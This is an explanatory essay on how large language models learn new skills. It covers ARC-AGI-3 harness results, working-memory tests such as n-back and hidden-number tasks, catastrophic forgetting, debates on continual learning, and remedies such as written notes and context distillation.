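The model contributed at least as much as the harness to Astra's 99.9% score, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness. With the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. With preserved reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3%, even on easier games.

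ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with human learning, because people remember at least some of what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is a bit like making a person forget everything after each move except what they wrote down.

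### Writing down the rules of a game

A harness can also specify how the model should learn. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present Schema, a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code to predict how each action will change the objects, and compares the predictions with what it has seen.

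Suppose a key slides a blue square to the right until it hits a wall. If the square starts one cell from a wall, the model might write a program in which each press moves it one cell. When the next press slides the square six cells, the prediction is wrong and the model corrects the program. Once the program reproduces every frame so far, the model can search it for a winning sequence of moves before playing that sequence in the real game. Moves inside the program don't count as actions, so Schema can use computation in place of practice in the real game.

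With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using Sol at maximum effort for the first result and Fable 5 for the second, and kept the higher score. The reruns make these figures somewhat higher than a single attempt would give, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 95% and Sol's original 13.3%. Sol's weights were the same for both scores, so the low score did not come from a fixed limit on what those weights could do.

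The result is weaker evidence about how well Sol learns by itself, because people supplied the method. A harness can also work on some games and fail on others. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had built it with only three of the public games in mind.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar to Schema without being told to. With the standard harness, it invented a shorthand for each game's rules and carried it forward in its notes. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. A line like this can replace a frame of 4,096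 cells. ARC Prize had seen other models take such notes, but Astra's were more precise and contained more information.

Astra built its own tools when a different harness let it run code. For a maze game with guards, it began with a pathfinding program, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats these results separately because its human testers could not run code.

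Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found Astra's notes "extraordinarily vindicating". In Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he says the key question is how robust this ability is. The high scores show that it works across 55 unfamiliar games, but those games all share a format and have rules that a short program can express.

Much smaller systems can learn the games in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model with 176 billion parameters on a single graphics card. It tries a few actions at a time and saves what it finds to files, including confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Some versions had extra training beforehand, but none changed their weights in response to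 the test games, so everything the agent learned about a new game was in its context and files.

### What a count of actions leaves out

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. This large margin suggests that Astra would also have done well against the original, stricter baseline. Once a frontier model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games.

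Part of the margin may come from how people chose to play. The testers earned money for finishing games, not for using few actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than working it out. The models didn't know how ARC Prize would score them either, but they reason at length before acting. So Astra needed fewer actions than the testers used, but the testers may not have needed all the actions they took.

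That reasoning is expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and nearly all of that was for their time. The electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The price of a model run covers much more than electricity, so these figures do not directly compare energy use. But people clearly learned the games with far less computing power than any current model appears to need.

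A bigger gap in the measure is that it leaves out earlier training. The number of actions reflects the experience in Chollet's formula but not the priors, so Ben would beat Ana by this count. ARC Prize tries to make priors less important by keeping the test games private and unlike the public ones. That prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer could still train it on thousands of generated games of the same kind. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show how much relevant practice it had. Human players also have priors, including years of experience with objects and often with video games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a frontier LLM can acquire a new skill with as little practice as a person, but not which of them is more efficient on Chollet's full definition.

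The games are also much more clearly defined than most of what people learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. Players have to discover the goal, but the designers have fixed it, and the game signals when a player reaches it. People learning to run a shop or do original research get no such signal. Marcus expects models to struggle with open-ended tasks like these and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

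AI's recent proofs of famous theorems fit that prediction, since proving them is far harder than any of the games but still has a clear test of success. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

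## Working memory and the context window

GPT-6 Astra did much better at unfamiliar games when the harness preserved its reasoning between turns. People keep track of their own thinking with working memory. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) defines this as the ability to hold and manipulate information relevant to a task for a short time. A person can keep only a few items in mind, while an LLM's context window can hold a million tokens. This doesn't necessarily mean the LLM has better working memory, because looking something up in a long text is different from keeping track of it.

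### About four chunks

Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974 that working memory has several components. The phonological loop holds sounds for about two seconds, and silent repetition refreshes them. The visuospatial sketchpad holds images and locations. The central executive directs attention and determines what to keep, change or drop. Baddeley later added an episodic buffer, which combines the contents of the other components with long-term memory. To multiply 27 by 4, someone might work out 20 × 4 and repeat "eighty" in the phonological loop while the central executive directs attention to 7 × 4, and then add the 28.

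In 2001, Nelson Cowan estimated that people can hold about four chunks when they can't rehearse or regroup the items. A chunk is a group of items that a person can treat as one because long-term memory already connects them. Few people could repeat the twelve digits of 106617891969 after hearing them once, but someone who knows the dates of the Norman Conquest, the French Revolution and the first Moon landing can remember them as three chunks: 1066, 1789 and 1969. As people learn more about a subject, they can therefore hold more information about it in the same number of chunks.

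### What plays this part in an LLM?

Four things in an LLM could serve as working memory: the context window, the KV cache, activations (the network's internal vectors during a forward pass), and written notes, including a chain of thought and any summary or file the harness lets the model keep.

| Store | Capacity | Decay | Interference | Manipulation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human working memory | About four chunks | Seconds without rehearsal | Similar items get confused | A person can change items silently | The person directs attention |
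| Context window | Up to about a million tokens in many models | None until the harness removes text | Similar passages compete | New text can correct old text | User, harness and model all add text |
| KV cache | Covers the text in the context window | None while the software keeps it | Same as for the context window | None apart from changes to the text | Serving software |
| Activations | Thousands of numbers per token in each layer | Most disappear after the pass | Items mix within the same vectors | Every layer changes them | Learned weights |
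| Written notes | Whatever the harness allows | None, but rewriting can lose details | Shorter notes leave fewer competing items | The model can revise them | The model, within the harness's rules |

Notes are the closest match in function to working memory, because the model can choose what to write and update it as the task continues. Activations are more like silent thought, but most last for only one pass. The KV cache preserves some of their results, but its contents depend only on the text and the weights. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) points out that chance enters only when the software picks a token, so a random choice that never becomes a token is not recorded anywhere.

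### Was this letter here n steps ago?

In an n-back test, people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. In the series K, T, R, T, the last T is a match in a 2-back test. In a 3-back test it would be a lure, a letter that appeared recently but in the wrong position. People do worse as n grows, and lures cause many of their mistakes.

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) reported a similar decline in OpenAI's models of the time. But *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) found that weak models often made errors consistent with a different n. GPT-3.5 tended to start with the right task and drift to another as its errors accumulated, so some of the apparent memory limit was a failure to follow the instructions.

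Gong and Zhang examined whether attention causes this limit. They trained small transformers on sequences of 24 letters, training 50 separate models for each n. Models with one layer and one attention head became less accurate as n increased, and their attention spread over more positions. They suggested that this spreading caused the limit, although most of their larger models were over 95% accurate.

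*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their median sensitivity fell from 2.57 in the 1-back test to 0.52 in the 6-back test. If a model errs equally often on matches and non-matches, a sensitivity of 2.57 means it accepts about 90% of matches and 10% of non-matches, while 0.52 means it accepts about 60% and 40%. In the 2-back test, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures, which repeated an item one step from the correct position, but only 4% of other non-matches.

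The models' errors in the 2-back test came mostly from interference by other letters. When the models missed a true match, the most important attention heads had focused away from the target letter in only 16% of cases. When the models wrongly accepted a lure, a letter that matched one in the wrong position, a simple classifier could usually detect the wrong position from their activations. This information had little effect on the models' answers. Sharpening attention raised sensitivity by a median of only 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60.

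The 2024 explanation applies mainly to transformers with a single attention layer. Such a layer produces a weighted average of earlier letters, which makes it hard to compare two of them. With two layers, the first can copy the letter from n steps back into the current position, and the second can compare the two. Gong trained two-layer transformers with suitable position codes, and their performance did not decline as n grew.

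Gong's study tested 15 models, the newest of which were from the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, and all of them had to answer in a single pass. A late-2026 model can write down the last few letters before it answers, so these scores are a poor guide to how well it would do.

### Can a model think of a number?

All the letters in an n-back test remain in the context. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models could remember something that was not written anywhere. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After a standard acknowledgement, they asked "Is it 1?" in 200 separate conversations, "Is it 2?" in another 200, and so on.

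If a model really picks one number each time and its answers match that pick, its ten rates of "yes" should add up to about 1, even if it picks some numbers more often than others. For seven of the models the total was 0, because they answered "no" for every number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, but this was evidently a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20.

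Huang and colleagues also asked models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. This rose to only 21% when the researchers told it which object to use at every step, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. The lack of a hidden memory therefore can't by itself explain most of the failures.

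In Huang and colleagues' third test, each model had to think of four numbers, then copy, move and remove them according to instructions that always leave two equal numbers. Without written reasoning, most models got two equal numbers in less than 6% of trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150. The researchers call written reasoning an "architectural bypass" because the model still doesn't keep track of the numbers without writing them down. For learning a skill, that distinction matters only if writing them down is too slow or expensive, or if the software running the model discards what the model writes.

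*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model that sees only the public conversation can't reliably keep a secret. Suppose the model's answers so far in a game of hangman fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player asks whether the word contains an F. The correct answer is no if the secret word is "jazz" and yes if it is "fuzz". But the model's input is the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is also the same.

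The proof shows only that a model can't make a fresh random choice and keep it without writing it somewhere. A model that always chose "jazz" could answer consistently without storing anything during the game, because the choice would already be in its weights. A model could also derive its word from the exact wording of the player's first message.

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a model could keep track of a secret word by stopping games of Hangman after four turns and making five copies of each conversation. In each copy, they asked the model about a different word that fitted the clues. To pass, it had to confirm only the word it had named as its secret. Qwen3-235B passed 12% of games when it had only the public conversation, 98% when it kept its private reasoning, and 100% when the harness had it update a short private note. The notes were usually under 100 tokens long, about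 a tenth the length of the reasoning. The weights were the same each time, so the model's failure came from having nowhere private to write.

Current products can still have this problem. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode as the host. The host chooses a five-digit number and, after each guess, tells the player how many digits are correct and how many are in the right place. In every game, ChatGPT said it had chosen a number but later contradicted its own answers. The first contradiction came between the fourth and seventh turns.

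Some current LLM systems don't have this limit. OpenAI lets developers carry reasoning over from one turn to the next, and newer Claude models keep theirs by default. A harness can also store the number in ordinary computer memory and use a program to score the guesses.

### Finding a fact and tracking a change

*War and Peace* is about 750,000 tokens long, so it fits into GPT-5.6 Sol's context window. Answering a question about one scene requires the model to retrieve the right passage, while working out where every character is after hundreds of journeys requires it to keep a record and update it correctly after each one.

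Retrieval has improved quickly. In one hard test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported in March that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for Astra over the same range.

Maintenance is harder. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models on recall, keeping track of changes, and learning patterns from examples. One task has 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The model reads a long list of swaps and has to say where the balls on one table ended up. If each swap takes about a dozen tokens to describe, an input of 512,000 tokens contains roughly 43,000 swaps, but only about 430 affect that table, few enough for a person to follow with pen and paper.

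At this length, frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly perfect recall. But when tracking cups, coins or market orders, they often did no better than a simple guess. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, although a short program could solve the cup task. They also allowed only about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, but in a separate test of open reasoning models on shorter inputs, doubling this allowance brought little further improvement. The study did not include Astra or Anthropic's Fable models, so maintenance may have improved since, as retrieval has.

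Long inputs can also make simpler questions harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens and found that the models used evidence near the middle least. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that retrieval became steadily less accurate as competing information accumulated, even in models with over 600 billion parameters. This resembles the interference in Gong's n-back tests, where the correct letter was also available.

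An agent may not need most of its history in the context anyway. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, had models write a summary after every action, then started a new context with only the task and that summary. They tested this on repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) and on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1):

| Model | Test | Full history | Summary after every action |
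|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 84.3% |

With these summaries, the median task never needed more than 7,000 to 9,000 tokens of context at once. This works partly because the agent can still inspect the files it has changed. Some tasks need the full record, since a short summary can't preserve every result in a long series of coin tosses. Belcak and colleagues suggest keeping such records outside the context, where the model can search them.

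### Does a small memory help learning?

Perhaps having room for only four chunks in working memory helps people learn by forcing them to look for general rules. Jeffrey Elman made a related argument in his 1993 paper on "the importance of starting small". He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network had to learn that "see" agrees with "boys", although "dogs" is closer.

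The network failed when it had its full memory and the complete set of sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman first erased its memory after every three or four words, then gradually lengthened the interval. Elman argued that a short memory hides the complicated sentences, so the network first learns word classes and simple agreement, which help it learn the longer patterns later. Children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

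Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to replicate the advantage of starting small in 1999. Their networks learned similar artificial languages well from full sentences, without an initial memory limit. Starting with simple sentences often made learning worse, especially when the language had realistic restrictions on which nouns and verbs go together. These restrictions provide clues to the structure of long sentences, and a learner that starts small misses those clues. Elman's networks also started with very small random weights, which may have held back the ones trained on everything at once.

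Recent evidence from language models also gives only weak support to the idea that a small memory helps learning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training on longer contexts improved performance up to a point and then reduced it. The decline usually began when the training window was 15 to 32 times as long as the average test text. This suggests that a training window can be too long for the intended task, but not that a very small one forces a model to form better abstractions. LLM developers often begin pretraining with shorter passages and lengthen them later, but the fact that shorter passages require less computation is enough to explain this practice.

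### Learning during a task

Someone learning a new game has to remember what they tried, what happened, and what they concluded. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a model that keeps its conclusions can learn much better without any change to its weights.

Good notes can also provide some of the benefits of chunking. ARC Prize quotes one in which Astra wrote "9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)" to record where to click for three different operations. Astra could then plan in terms of operations without having to rediscover what each part of the screen did. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, Astra can keep such notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text for details missing from the notes.

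A model can have all the evidence it needs in its context and still learn the wrong rule. Most models in the study by Yen and colleagues failed to benefit from longer inputs, even though more examples should make a pattern easier to learn. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to predict market movements from a long list of examples. In two of the examples, the answer matched the last number in the data. The model treated this as a general rule without checking it against the other examples, and got the new case wrong. More memory would not have helped, because those examples were already in its context.

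## Learning that lasts beyond one session

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need, but in a new session it has to start again unless the software running it kept its notes. A person who learned the game would still know it next week, and would probably learn a similar one faster. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for this kind of lasting improvement after the main training has ended.

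### How the brain keeps what it learns

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation and recall his childhood, but he forgot new events within minutes. He later practised tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror. Over three days he got much better at it, although each day he didn't remember trying it before. So the brain can learn some skills even when it can't form new memories of events.

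In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained why a brain might need both a fast store and a slow one. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus records an experience after a single exposure. It stores similar experiences in quite different groups of neurons, so the memories don't get mixed up. The neocortex changes its synapses gradually, which lets it pick out what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, and the neocortex learns a little from each replay. A child who sees a penguin can remember it at once, while the child's neocortex slowly learns that some birds can't fly, without forgetting that most can.

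An LLM also has a fast store, its context, and a slow one, its weights. But nothing moves information from the context to the weights while people use the model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* says LLMs don't learn continually because they have nothing that does the hippocampus's job. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, the condition Molaison had. That comparison slightly understates LLMs' limitation, because Molaison's practice with the mirror still changed his brain.

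### Why new training can erase an old skill

One remedy is to keep training the model on the data it processes in use, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on earlier ones. Researchers have known about this problem since the early days of neural networks.

Even a network with two weights can forget an old task while learning a new one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0). The weights (0.5, 0.5) solve task A. If the network then trains only on task B, w₁ rises to 1, while w₂ stays the same because its input is 0. The network now outputs 1.5 on task A instead of 1. The weights (1, 0) solve both tasks, and the network would approach them if its training alternated between A and B. It therefore lost task A because of the training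 order, not because it lacked the capacity for both tasks.

Replay in the brain mixes old and new experiences. Engineers can copy it by storing old training examples and mixing them in with new ones, but the store grows with every task. They have also tried to limit changes to the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.

How much a training step on task B damages performance on task A depends on how much the two tasks overlap. A small step on task B changes the output on task A by about −η ∇f_A·∇L_B, where η is the step size, f_A is the output on task A and L_B is the error on task B. If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the step barely changes the output on task A. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.1 in size in 100 dimensions and about 0.001 in a million. Real gradients are not random, but this suggests why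 larger networks might forget less.

### Is forgetting still the main problem?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) argues that larger networks retain more of what they learn, and that the field spent years on the wrong problem. Researchers mostly studied catastrophic forgetting in small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks overlap less. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and it does so more in larger networks.

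Lampinen's best evidence is that companies already train LLMs in several stages on very different data, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Even when a network seems to forget, the knowledge is often still in its earlier layers, and retraining the output layers can bring it back.

This is good evidence that an LLM can learn several very different things in sequence. It is weaker evidence that a model could keep learning from every user, because developers choose the data for each training stage, can limit how far the model drifts from its earlier version, and can test the result before release. An office assistant that updated its weights after each conversation would have none of these safeguards by default. Lampinen accepts that scale has reduced but not eliminated both forgetting and loss of plasticity, where earlier training makes a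 network worse at learning later tasks.

The harder problem, on this view, is making each skill speed up learning the next. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand some of the old ones better as a result. Suppose someone needs 100 hours to learn a first programming language, and each language after that takes 20% less time than the one before. Ten languages then take about 446 hours, instead of the 1,000 they would take with no speedup. LLMs have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but Lampinen finds that they can't necessarily learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as that training would suggest.

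For skill acquisition, a model's failure to learn faster with experience matters more than forgetting. A model that forgot nothing but learned its thousandth skill as slowly as its first would still fall further and further behind a person. Lampinen suspects that the sharp boundary between context and weights may be part of the cause, because the brain has no such boundary. Its synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, and its memory for events works over minutes as well as years.

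### Patel's employee who never improves

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued in June of that year that the lack of continual learning would keep LLMs from replacing most office workers. The argument has four steps:

1. Employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of raw intelligence.
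2. A user can correct an LLM during a session, but the model loses what it learned when the session ends.
3. Reinforcement learning could make the improvement last, but someone would have to build a training environment for each small part of a job.
4. So LLMs may be able to do many of an employee's tasks and still be unable to do the job.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. When he rewrote a few of a model's bad paragraphs, its suggestions for the next ones became good, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his style. He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment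 would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed the third step. He argued that people on the job mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning could work the same way, using a colleague's comments or the model's own judgement of its work. He thought that current models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each experience, but that these were differences of degree and already shrinking. For the podcast tasks, he expected ordinary fine-tuning and a bit of reinforcement learning to be enough. Other readers suggested giving the model a file of good examples of Patel's editing.

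Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, accepted most of the argument but put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate much of AI research by then, which would bring forward inventions that might otherwise take until 2032.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. This would be a waste if models were about to learn such things on the job. Patel agreed that, for common tools, it's cheaper to train a skill once than to have every copy learn it separately, but he said most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace. At a dinner, a biologist told him she had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, and an AI researcher said it would be easy to train a network for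 that. But it wouldn't be worth building one network for the way a particular lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

The companies' spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, because a company that expected continual learning in three years would still want a model that could use Excel now. Since he wrote, models have become much better at learning within a session, as their scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. A late-2026 model might well learn the lab's slides from a few dozen labelled examples in its context. Models have improved less at retaining what they learn, so the biologist's assistant would need those examples again the next morning unless the harness had saved them.

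The saxophone comparison applies only to some skills. The rules of a game fit on a page, and a model can read them back in a second, but nobody can explain in writing how to shape a note on a saxophone well enough for a beginner to do it. What a podcast's audience will enjoy can probably be explained only in part. But unlike a beginner, an LLM that reads Patel's notes can already write and edit, and needs only to learn how he likes it done.

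### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Steven Byrnes, who also thinks the cortex has a better learning algorithm than LLMs do, gave a more general argument in March 2026. Imagine that a company removes all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training data. After training, it puts linear-algebra textbooks in the model's context window. At about 300,000 tokens each, three would fit in a window of a million tokens. Could the model now use the subject and add to it, as someone could who had studied the books for a year? Byrnes expects it to fail, for these reasons:

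1. Working in a field requires fluent use of many concepts that depend on one another. Eigenvalues, for example, make sense only to someone who understands linear maps, and linear maps only to someone who understands vectors.
2. An LLM can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are in its weights, because it saw people use them many times in training.
3. Putting textbooks in the context leaves the weights unchanged.
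4. So the model will not become fluent in linear algebra. Nor could LLMs with fixed weights build a new science over decades, since its concepts would not be in anyone's training data.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Byrnes supports with the example of a program that learns an Atari game by changing its weights over a million moves. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict the program's moves, then freeze its weights. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its activations. Byrnes says it could imitate a few such changes but not millions that build on each other, even with a long chain of thought.

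One reader asked why knowledge should count only if it is in the weights, since an agent could record what it learns in a database and look it up when needed. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC, is given a database containing a thousand textbooks and has to design a cheaper laser scanner. Grog looks up a safety rule for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what "laser" or "pulsed" means. He would have to study for years before he could use the database, and that study would change his brain.

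The reader objected that LLMs, unlike Grog, already understand most of what is in the textbooks. Byrnes replied that nobody yet understands the sciences of 2100, so a person or model today given textbooks on them would be in Grog's position. The reply is fair for a science with almost no connection to existing ones. Linear algebra is a poor example because a model that knew the rest of mathematics would already understand numbers, functions and proofs, and could follow the definition of a vector from there.

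Another reader argued that activations could in principle hold as much as weights do. For a single token, there is even an exact equivalence. Let a be the vector that reaches a feed-forward block when the token has no textbook before it, and a′ the vector that reaches it when the textbook is in the context. The block's first step multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. Now remove the textbook and change the weights by

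ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa).

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa′, so the changed weights give the same result without the textbook as the old weights gave with it. For example, if W = (2, 1), a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1), the old weights give 2 without the textbook and 3 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (1, 0), so the new weights are (3, 1), which give 3 without the textbook. Similar formulas work for the more complicated blocks in recent models.

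So a cached textbook can have the same effect as a change in weights. But the required change is different for each token, and one set of new weights may not work for all of them. The equivalence is also not evidence that the model has understood the book, because it holds even if the context is gibberish. Byrnes granted that a network with a billion numbers in its running state could, in principle, imitate another network that is learning. He doubted that training would ever find such a solution, or that anyone could afford to run it.

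### Can a frozen model learn how to learn?

A reader who writes as glazgogabgolab offered evidence that training might produce a transformer that can learn with its weights frozen. Researchers had trained transformers on records of other programs learning by reinforcement, and the transformers could then apparently learn new tasks in context. Byrnes asked whether a transformer had ever gone on to beat the best score its teacher reached in those records. If a man watches a friend work out how to beat a video game's final boss and then does it himself in two tries, he has learned how to beat the boss but hasn't necessarily become better at learning. Glazgogabgolab conceded that the graph they were discussing did not settle this, but still thought that related experiments showed learning on quite different tasks.

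Byrnes's test is a good one, and ARC-AGI-3 comes close to it, because nobody shows the model how to play. When Byrnes wrote in March that he had seen no convincing case of frozen models learning this way, even the best models scored almost nothing on these games. By September, Astra had a nearly perfect score when the harness preserved its reasoning. A frozen LLM can therefore discover how to do something it has never seen anyone do. Byrnes's larger claim remains open, because each game has only a handful of rules, and they don't build on one another for years.

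Nobody seems to have run the linear-algebra experiment. Training a frontier model is expensive, and removing linear algebra from its training data would also remove a lot of physics, statistics and computer graphics. A fair test would need a second model whose developers removed a similar amount of unrelated text. Training a copy of the first model on the textbooks would also help, by showing how much better a model does after training on the books than with them in its context. If the copy did much better on problems that the books don't solve, Byrnes's second premise would look strong. Researchers could run a cheaper version with Talkie, a language model trained only on old texts, using later discoveries in place of linear algebra.

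### What AI mathematics says about new concepts

The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is the best available substitute. The proofs of the cycle double cover conjecture, VP ≠ VNP and the exact exponent for matrix multiplication can't have been in the training data, because nobody had found them before.

A long proof usually defines new objects, proves facts about them and uses those facts later. To write one, a model has to keep track of ideas that were not in its training data and combine them. Success at this is evidence against the strong claim that LLMs fail whenever they have to reason with many new, connected ideas in context. It also makes it more likely that a late-2026 model could learn linear algebra from a textbook, at least well enough to solve hard problems with it.

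Byrnes says that a model that has read billions of lines of code can do eight-hour programming tasks without learning, because it can combine things it already knows in new ways. The same could be true of the proofs, since the conjectures were all stated in terms of familiar concepts, such as graphs and polynomials, and people had worked on them for years.

But the line between combining old concepts and inventing a new one is not sharp. People were solving systems of linear equations about two thousand years ago, and Giuseppe Peano gave the modern definition of a vector space only in 1888. His definition uses only sets, addition and multiplication, yet the vector space was a new concept, and its value became clear from how much mathematics people later built on it. By that standard, it is too early to judge what AI has contributed. If a model introduced a concept this year without help from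 people, and other models used it to build a substantial theory, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes.

Byrnes also points out that some AI systems for mathematics depend on software that checks every step, while people did mathematics for thousands of years without it. This dependence limits how far the evidence from mathematics extends to other sciences, but it isn't a reason to think that fixed weights are the obstacle.

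The proofs are also evidence of what a model can learn in one long session, but weak evidence about whether it could build on such work for twenty years.

### Written memory

The simplest remedy is to save what the model learned as text. At the end of a task, an agent writes a useful fact or procedure to a file, and the software running the agent adds that file to the context next time or lets the model search for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reads project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, and agents can load "skill files" that explain how to do a particular kind of task. Notes are easy to inspect, correct and delete, and they can't damage what the model has already learned because they leave its weights unchanged.

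Notes help only if the model writes down the right things and knows when to use them. Patel found that Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. A comment in the code would probably have prevented this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes the opposite mistake, using a note that isn't relevant. When the context began with a note about an apple, Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5, already an old model, always brought it up. According to the essay, both problems should shrink as models improve, especially if developers train them to use notes.

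An agent can also save what it has learned by rewriting its harness, the program that runs its model. In one experiment, a coding agent called SICA repeatedly edited its own harness, guided by its test results. Its success rate on software repairs rose from 17% to 53%, while its model's weights stayed the same. Most current models do far better than 53% on such repairs from the start, but the gain shows that a frozen model can make a lasting improvement to the system around it.

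Saving notes is more like keeping a diary than like the way the neocortex consolidates memories during sleep. The model has to reread the notes in every session, they take up space in its context, and even a thousand notes about a craft don't make it as fluent as someone who has practised it.

### Moving the context into the weights

Context distillation tries to give the model that fluency by training it to behave as though a document were still in its context. It works roughly like this:

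1. Put the document in the context and have the model generate many questions about it.
2. Record the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of its answers.
3. Take the document away and adjust the weights until the model gives nearly the same probabilities without it.

Training minimises D(p(y | c, x; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′)), where c is the document, x a question, y the answer, θ the old weights and θ′ the new ones. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The model is its own teacher, so it can only learn what it could already do with the document in its context. If Byrnes is right that a model with a textbook in its context can't use the subject fluently, simple distillation won't fix that.

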